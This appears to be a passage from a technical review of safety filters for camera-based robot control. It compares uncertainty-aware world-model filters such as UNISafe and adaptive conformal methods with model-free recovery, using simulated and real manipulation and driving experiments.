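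The overlap depends on how finely one divides the latent space. The separate encoder's overlap was 52–54% with 50 cells for the latent state instead of 100, and 37% with 200, but it was the lowest of the three each time. Refusals also depend on more than overlap. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of the safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder, so having the information is not enough if it is in a form that is hard for the classifier to use.

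The experiment used one maze and one world model, so the weak result for adding labels to the model's loss may not generalize. The world model was trained to predict its next latent state and infer the actions between states, but not to reconstruct images. A model trained to reconstruct images may be more likely to retain the block in its latent state, although a small block has little effect on reconstruction loss too.

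If the latent state omits the block, a planner produces the same plan whether the path is clear or blocked, and a policy trained in imagination chooses the same action. Longer searches and more training don't help, because both scenes have the same latent state before planning or training begins.

Model-free recovery may have an advantage here because the critic and actor in Recovery RL process the image with their own convolutional layers, which learn from violations much as the separate encoder does. This inference has not been tested. Mootz and colleagues also had many more unsafe examples to learn from, 16.8% of their transitions compared with 1.8% in Recovery RL's block data. The advantage disappears if the model-free policy uses a world model's latent state, as Safe SLAC does.

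### When the real dynamics change

All three kinds of policy depend on the recorded transitions, so they can become outdated when objects start to behave differently. If somebody replaces the blocks in a stack with lighter ones that look the same, a model-free critic misjudges pushes, a planner's model keeps predicting the old motion, and a policy trained in imagination was trained on that same motion. A policy driving a car has the same problem when the road suddenly becomes slippery.

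This case overlaps with omission, because a single image doesn't show a block's weight. A recurrent model could estimate the weight from how the block responds to the first touch, but only if the training data included blocks of different weights.

Any method that stores all its old data learns slowly from new transitions at first. If Recovery RL has 20,000 transitions with heavy blocks and adds 100 with light ones, an average batch of 1,000 contains about five of the new ones. The dynamics model may still adapt sooner than the critic, because it can learn from every movement of a light block, while the critic learns mainly from violations. No experiment described so far tests this directly.

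The table shows how each fault reaches each kind of policy:

| Fault | Planner at run time | Policy trained in imagination | Model-free policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Affects the later steps of each plan; a new image resets it | Affects the states it practises on; no image resets it | No predicted states, but errors can build up in the critic |
| Invention | The search may select an invented escape | The policy may learn an invented escape | The actor may learn a movement with an invented low score |
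| Confident bias | The same mistake can return in every plan | The safety check and the recovery action share the mistake | The critic can be confidently wrong too |
| Omission by the encoder | Same plan for safe and unsafe scenes | Same action for safe and unsafe scenes | Its own encoder may keep the information |
| Information missing from the image | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Changed dynamics | Outdated model and critic | Outdated critic and policy | Outdated critic and actor |

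When a dynamics model is wrong, the robot can often detect the error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next image. If the lighter block moves twice as far as the model predicted, the two states will usually differ. A purely model-free policy makes no such prediction, so it can push the same block without producing any measurable error until the stack begins to fall.

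## Noticing bad predictions and acting on them

A robot can check a prediction before it acts, by testing whether several networks agree about what will happen, or afterwards, by comparing the prediction with the next camera image. UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, checks before the robot acts and treats an unfamiliar prediction as if it were an accident. The filter in Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* checks afterwards and becomes more cautious when the world model has just been wrong. Both filters build on LatentSafe, so each has a world model, a learned safety value and a recovery policy trained in imagination.

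### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

UNISafe adds a number u to the latent state, which measures how much an ensemble of networks disagrees about the transition leading to that state. If u is above a threshold ε, the transition counts as a failure. The failure margin l(z) becomes:

min( l(z), κ · (ε − u) )

Here κ is a positive constant. Suppose the gripper twists a block in a way that nobody recorded, and the world model predicts that the stack will stay up, with a margin of 0.6. If ε is 0.5, κ is 1 and u is 0.9, the second term and the new margin are both −0.4.

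The safety value is the lowest safety margin along an imagined path, so an implausible jump in the prediction counts as a failure even if the later states look safe. For example, a car that drives into an obstacle and reappears in a safe place no longer gets a good score. The recovery policy trains on the same values, so it also learns to avoid these jumps.

Berger and colleagues found that an ensemble's disagreement does not stay informative over long predictions, and they cite UNISafe as one of the methods that assume it does. Keeping the lowest margin weakens this objection, because the disagreement has to be high only at the step where the imagined path leaves the data, and they found it reliable for single steps. But a path that drifts away through many small errors, none large enough to cross ε, would still go undetected.

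### Measuring disagreement

For block plucking, the ensemble has five networks, separate from the world model. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for each of the 1,536 numbers in the next latent state. Seo and colleagues also tried training several copies of the world model's dynamics, but found the uncertainty estimates less reliable.

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy or because the networks lack data. Only a lack of data should count as unfamiliar. UNISafe separates the two with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

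u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

H is the Rényi entropy, which is larger for wider distributions. Noise that every network expects widens the distributions in both terms and cancels out, while disagreement widens only the first. With entropy of order 2 and normal distributions, there is an exact formula. For two networks whose predictions are d apart and have the same standard deviation σ, it is:

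u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))

Suppose the two networks predict how far a block will tilt:

| Predicted tilts | Standard deviation of each | Variance of the two means | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° and 8° | 1° | 9 | 0.69 |
| 2° and 8° | 6° | 9 | 0.12 |
| 5° and 5° | 6° | 0 | 0 |

A simpler measure, the variance of the predicted means, gives the top two rows the same score. But when both networks predict a lot of noise, their predictions largely overlap, so a gap of 6° between their means is weak evidence that they lack data.

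In a test where a simulated car had to avoid a region missing from its data, the choice between the Jensen–Rényi divergence and the simpler variance hardly mattered. The safety value reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 with the first and 0.93 with the second. Including the action made a larger difference, as a method that estimated how common each latent state was in the data scored 0.77, compared with 0.92 when it considered the state and action together.

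### Setting the threshold

If the threshold ε is too low, the filter stops harmless movements, and if ε is too high, the filter lets unfamiliar ones through. In the car test, raising ε by 0.3 reduced the balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71, and lowering ε by 0.3 reduced it to 0.90.

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold from held-out data that limits how often new data will exceed it. For block plucking they used 100 recordings that the networks had not trained on:

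1. Calculate u for every transition in each recording.
2. For each recording, find the level that 95% of its values of u stay below.
3. Sort the 100 levels and set ε to the 96th smallest.

The 96 comes from rounding up 0.95 × 101. If a new recording comes from the same source, its level is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than ε is therefore at least 96/101, or about 95%. This holds even if the networks are poor, but the threshold is then less useful.

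UNISafe is guaranteed to label no more than 5% of transitions as unfamiliar in at least 95% of new recordings of the same kind. In a run of 60 steps, that allows up to three false alarms. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of truly unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch, because the calibration data contain no labelled examples of them. It also doesn't ensure that predictions for transitions labelled familiar are correct. Seo and colleagues describe it as an assurance about one component that does not extend to the safety of the whole system.

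The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that could have been collected. A physical Jenga experiment used 30 calibration recordings and a target of 90%. With a calibration set of that size, there is about a 4% chance that the true rate is below 80%.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated conformal prediction on unsafe actions instead of familiar ones. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 recordings, sorted the filter's risk scores, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest. A new unsafe action from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of getting through. This limit is closer to what a robot's owner cares about, but it requires hundreds of labelled accidents and doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left extending the limit to a planner's actions for future work.

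### The block-plucking test

For block plucking, Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 recordings of the task policy, some safe and some unsafe. They then ran the same policy with each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| CQL | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 2% |
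| COMBO | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 55% |
| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with the simpler variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

UNISafe's failure rate was half that of the unfiltered policy and a third lower than LatentSafe's. The 0.10 difference from LatentSafe is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in these runs. But only some of the prevented failures became successes. The safe success rate was 0.04 higher than LatentSafe's, and the timeout rate was 0.07 higher.

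The version with the simpler variance failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although the paper reports that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. That version also ran out of time in more than a quarter of its runs, so separating noise from missing data helps here mainly by letting the robot finish in time.

### How close this comes to a same-data comparison

CQL (conservative Q-learning) is the model-free method in this table. According to the paper's appendix, Seo and colleagues trained its safety value and recovery policy only on recorded transitions, not imagined ones. But the policy, like Safe SLAC, learned from the world model's latent states rather than from raw pixels.

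COMBO is a related method that adds a world model. Seo and colleagues gave it CQL's pessimistic loss, applied to transitions that the world model generates.

This comes closest so far to comparing the two kinds of recovery on visual manipulation. The filters share the same task, cameras, starting conditions, safety Bellman equation and, judging by the description, training recordings.

The results give little support to the idea that using imagined transitions helps by itself. CQL failed in 33% of runs and LatentSafe in 30%, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. Their losses also differ, since LatentSafe has no pessimistic term. CQL and COMBO are better matched, and CQL, which doesn't use imagined transitions, failed less often (33% compared with 41%). UNISafe's clear advantage appeared only when the filter could also flag imagined transitions as unreliable.

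The comparison has some weaknesses. The pessimistic loss shifts the safety values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. Seo and colleagues therefore used calibration data to choose a threshold for the pessimistic methods, while the other filters used 0.1. CQL overrode only 2% of steps, and a stricter threshold might have prevented more failures. The table also scores each filter as a whole, so it can't show whether CQL's recovery actions were worse or just started too late.

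The appendix attributes CQL's limited results to gaps in the recordings. This is plausible because 3,000 runs of one task policy contain few examples of saving a stack. But a world model trained on the same recordings has the same gaps, and imagined transitions can fill them only where the model generalises correctly.

### Harder blocks and a real Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues repeated the test with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. The task policy failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with LatentSafe and 22% with UNISafe.

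In another test, the task policy was replaced with one that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. On the ordinary blocks, its failure rate was 44% without a filter and rose to 51% with LatentSafe. A recovery policy that relies on a wrong model can apparently cause accidents as well as fail to prevent them. With UNISafe, the failure rate fell to 15%, although 28% of runs ended in timeouts.

A softer way to use the same signal is to subtract the disagreement from the task policy's reward as a penalty. As with other penalties, a large enough reward can outweigh it. A policy trained this way on the recordings failed in 63% of runs on ordinary blocks and 95% on the harder ones. Adding UNISafe cut those rates to 26% and 36%.

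For the Jenga test, a real robot arm replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had each brought down the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe. Seo and colleagues had even given LatentSafe a stricter threshold, 0.2 instead of 0.05, because its safety values were too high.

This is a large difference on physical hardware, but all 50 sequences were known failures, so the test couldn't measure how often UNISafe spoils an attempt that would otherwise succeed. A person operating the arm with UNISafe on could still carefully tilt and slide blocks out, which is encouraging but doesn't measure that rate. The blocks were also in nearly the same arrangement every time.

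UNISafe also makes the robot stop and ask for human help if the ensemble's predictions for the recovery policy's own action disagree too much. In the Jenga task, changing the colour of the target block did not trigger this rule, but a much larger change in the scene did. Stopping is safer than LS3's approach of loosening the definition of safety, but it doesn't help once the tower is falling.

### Learning from the last error

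At every step, Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the new image. (The encoder also receives the prediction as an input, so the two are not fully independent, and the distance may understate the error.)

The filter then allows for a similar error in the next prediction. It searches the latent states within a radius q of the predicted one and uses the lowest safety value it finds. When the model has been accurate, q is small and the filter behaves much like LatentSafe. Larger errors increase q, which extends the search to worse states.

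The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that change over time. Ordinary conformal prediction fixes its threshold in advance and needs new data to resemble the calibration data. The adaptive version keeps correcting itself. The designer picks a target miss rate α, here 0.2, meaning that the error should exceed the radius in about 20% of steps. A working rate α_t then changes after each step:

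new α_t = old α_t + λ · (α − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.05. After t steps, the next radius is the k-th smallest error so far, where k is (t + 1)(1 − α_t) rounded up.

For an example, take ten past errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with a working rate of 0.20. Since 11 × 0.80 is 8.8, k is 9 and the radius is 0.7. Then something in the scene changes, and the next two errors are 1.9 and 1.5:

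- The error of 1.9 is a miss, so the working rate falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16. There are now 11 errors, and 12 × 0.84 is 10.08, so k is 11 and the radius jumps to 1.9.
- The error of 1.5 is within the radius, so the working rate rises to 0.16 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.17. There are now 12 errors, and 13 × 0.83 is 10.79, so k is still 11 and the radius falls to 1.5.

A miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every four hits, which is the target miss rate of 20%.

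Suppose each predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, and the lowest value within a given radius falls by 0.2 for each unit of radius. That lowest value is 0.36 with the original radius, 0.12 after the miss and 0.20 after the hit. With a threshold of 0.15, the filter switches to recovery after the miss and returns control one step later.

The filter reacts this quickly only when it has few past errors. With 100 small errors stored, one large error hardly changes the ranking. By the same formula, the radius jumps only after four large errors in a row, assuming the filter keeps every error from the run. A shorter memory or a larger λ would speed up the response but make the filter less stable.

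Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very wide search would include latent states that don't correspond to any possible scene. They set the cap with the same kind of conformal prediction that Seo and colleagues use for ε. At the start of a run, when there are no errors to learn from, the radius equals the cap, so the filter begins at its most cautious.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over a stream of data. For short robot tasks it is very weak. Cao and Bansal prove that, with a probability set by the calibration, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most:

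α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

T is the number of steps, and α_traj is the share of steps that the calibration allows to exceed the cap. With the settings for a simulated task, the limit is 0.3 + 17/T and holds with a probability of at least 95%. The limit is 47% for a run of 100 steps and above 100% for a run of 24 steps. The misses could also all occur in the few steps when the robot is in danger. The practical case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

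### ACoFi and the problem of self-consistency

ACoFi (Adaptive Conformal Filtering) uses the same updating rule but a different error. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the critic's score Q for an action with the target R that the critic would train towards after seeing the next image:

error = max(Q − R, 0)

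If the critic scored an action 0.40 and the target is 0.25, the error is 0.15. If the target is 0.45, the error is zero, because the result looks safer than expected. ACoFi raises the threshold for the task policy's next action according to how large these errors have been.

In a simulated driving task with images, Huriot and colleagues gave the robot 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could. A filter with a fixed threshold had 140 unsafe steps on average and reached 1.16 goals. ACoFi had 36 unsafe steps and 1.20 goals with α at 0.2, or 20 unsafe steps and 0.80 goals with α at 0.1. The task policy reached 5.92 goals without a filter, so both filters reduced the number of goals reached by about 80% or more.

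A step counted as unsafe if the learned safety value fell below zero, whether or not the car hit anything. An error in that value therefore affects the filter and the score in the same way.

Cao and Bansal make a similar criticism of the error signal itself. Q and R both come from a critic trained on the world model's predictions, so they can agree even when the model is wrong.

### A slippery road

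Cao and Bansal tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings with ordinary grip, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the run they show, the car entered the zone at step 10. It crashed with LatentSafe, UNISafe or ACoFi, and avoided the obstacle only with Cao and Bansal's filter.

UNISafe's ensemble disagreement, u, stayed below its threshold until the crash. Across a range of positions and headings, it was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside. The ensemble calculates u from the current latent state and the proposed action, before the action is taken. If the latent state contains no sign that the road is slippery, nothing in the networks' inputs would make their predictions differ more inside the zone.

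ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The car travelled further than the model predicted, but the critic scored the states it reached as at least as safe as expected. The critic was trained on imagined driving at the normal speed, at which the car could still have turned away.

The distance between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The radius grew, the worst-case safety value fell, and the recovery policy took over early enough to steer around the obstacle. This is a single illustrated run, so it shows how the signals differ but not how often each filter would fail.

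### The vase and the tomato

In the simulated manipulation task with the globe and the vase, Cao and Bansal first ran the filters with the world model's natural errors. Their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'.

They then deliberately made the world model worse by changing how much time each prediction covered or by feeding it images that were two or four steps old. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often stalled. Its disagreement kept crossing the threshold, so the recovery policy repeatedly took over and the arm never got the globe to the shelf. Cao and Bansal suggest that contact and a large range of possible movements make disagreement more likely here than with the car. Their own filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

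It also left more runs unfinished than before. The recovery policy pulls the arm back, and the task policy then has to continue from a position it never trained on. An unfinished run usually does much less harm than a broken vase, since the robot can try again.

For the real arm tipping a tomato into a bin, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, which makes 480 runs:

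| Condition | Which filters rescued failed recordings |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | All four rescued a significant number |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter rescued many; LatentSafe and ACoFi very few |
| Images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter did best; the next best rescued half as many |

UNISafe did well on the sudden jerk because the movement itself was unfamiliar, unlike the old images.

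With only 20 failed recordings per condition, small differences could be chance, but a twofold difference is less likely to be. The replays also can't show UNISafe's main weakness, which is that the arm got stuck in simulation, because the recorded movements continue whatever the filter does.

The search for the worst latent state takes time. Each step took about 40 ms with Cao and Bansal's filter and 17 to 18 ms with the others. All fit within the 67 ms available at 15 steps a second.

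### Early warnings and late evidence

UNISafe can reject a movement that the robot has never tried, whereas Cao and Bansal's filter reacts only after a prediction error, which they list as a limitation. The filter worked on the slippery road because the car needed several steps to reach the obstacle. If one hard pull can bring down a stack, the first large error may occur when the stack is already falling.

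UNISafe's early warnings stop the robot from making some harmless movements. Huriot and colleagues criticise it for keeping the robot out of unseen regions even when they are safe. In one of the car tests, driving out of the mapped area was a safe but unfamiliar way to avoid an obstacle. Seo and colleagues switched off the penalty there by using the car's true position, which a robot with only cameras would not have.

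Caution is less necessary when there is more data. In the same car test, with 1,000 expert recordings and only 50 random ones, the safety value's balanced accuracy was 0.93 with UNISafe and 0.84 with LatentSafe. With 500 random recordings, it was 0.97 for both, but the data for a Jenga tower will probably never be that complete.

UNISafe applies its penalty during training, so the penalty affects which recovery actions the policy learns. Cao and Bansal adjust only when the robot switches to its recovery policy. That policy still comes from the original world model, so if the model is wrong about how a vase tips, the robot gets more time to carry out a possibly mistaken recovery. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* falls between these two approaches. It trains the filter against deliberate disturbances to the predicted latent states, with their size calibrated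 on 200 held-out recordings.

A robot could run both checks, since one evaluates the proposed action and the other evaluates the last result. Cao and Bansal's comparison doesn't include this combination. It might prevent more accidents, but it would tend to stall, as UNISafe does.

None of these checks can make up for an encoder that leaves out the hazard. If the latent state doesn't contain the block in the maze, the predicted and observed states can match while the ball rolls towards the block. The distance between the two states can also be large for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change in the lighting. ACoFi's error is less prone to this because it counts only changes that lower the safety value.

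ACoFi's check also needs only a critic and a new image, not a prediction of the next state. A model-free recovery policy could therefore use a version of it that compares each risk score with the target one step later. Its critic would at least have learned from real transitions, but it could still be consistently wrong about lighter blocks, and the comparison might not reveal the error.

Calibration is also a problem for both strategies, because the conformal limits hold only if the robot's runs resemble the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal point out that those recordings may contain no recovery actions, so once the filter intervenes, the robot may make movements that the calibration never covered. UNISafe's ensemble could then disagree about the recovery itself, which may partly explain why UNISafe stalls. In Cao and Bansal's filter, the errors during a recovery could exceed the cap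 on the radius, so the filter couldn't be conservative enough.

The obvious remedy is to record new runs with the filter switched on and calibrate again. The designer may have to do this several times, because each new threshold changes when the filter intervenes, so the next runs will differ from the recordings again.
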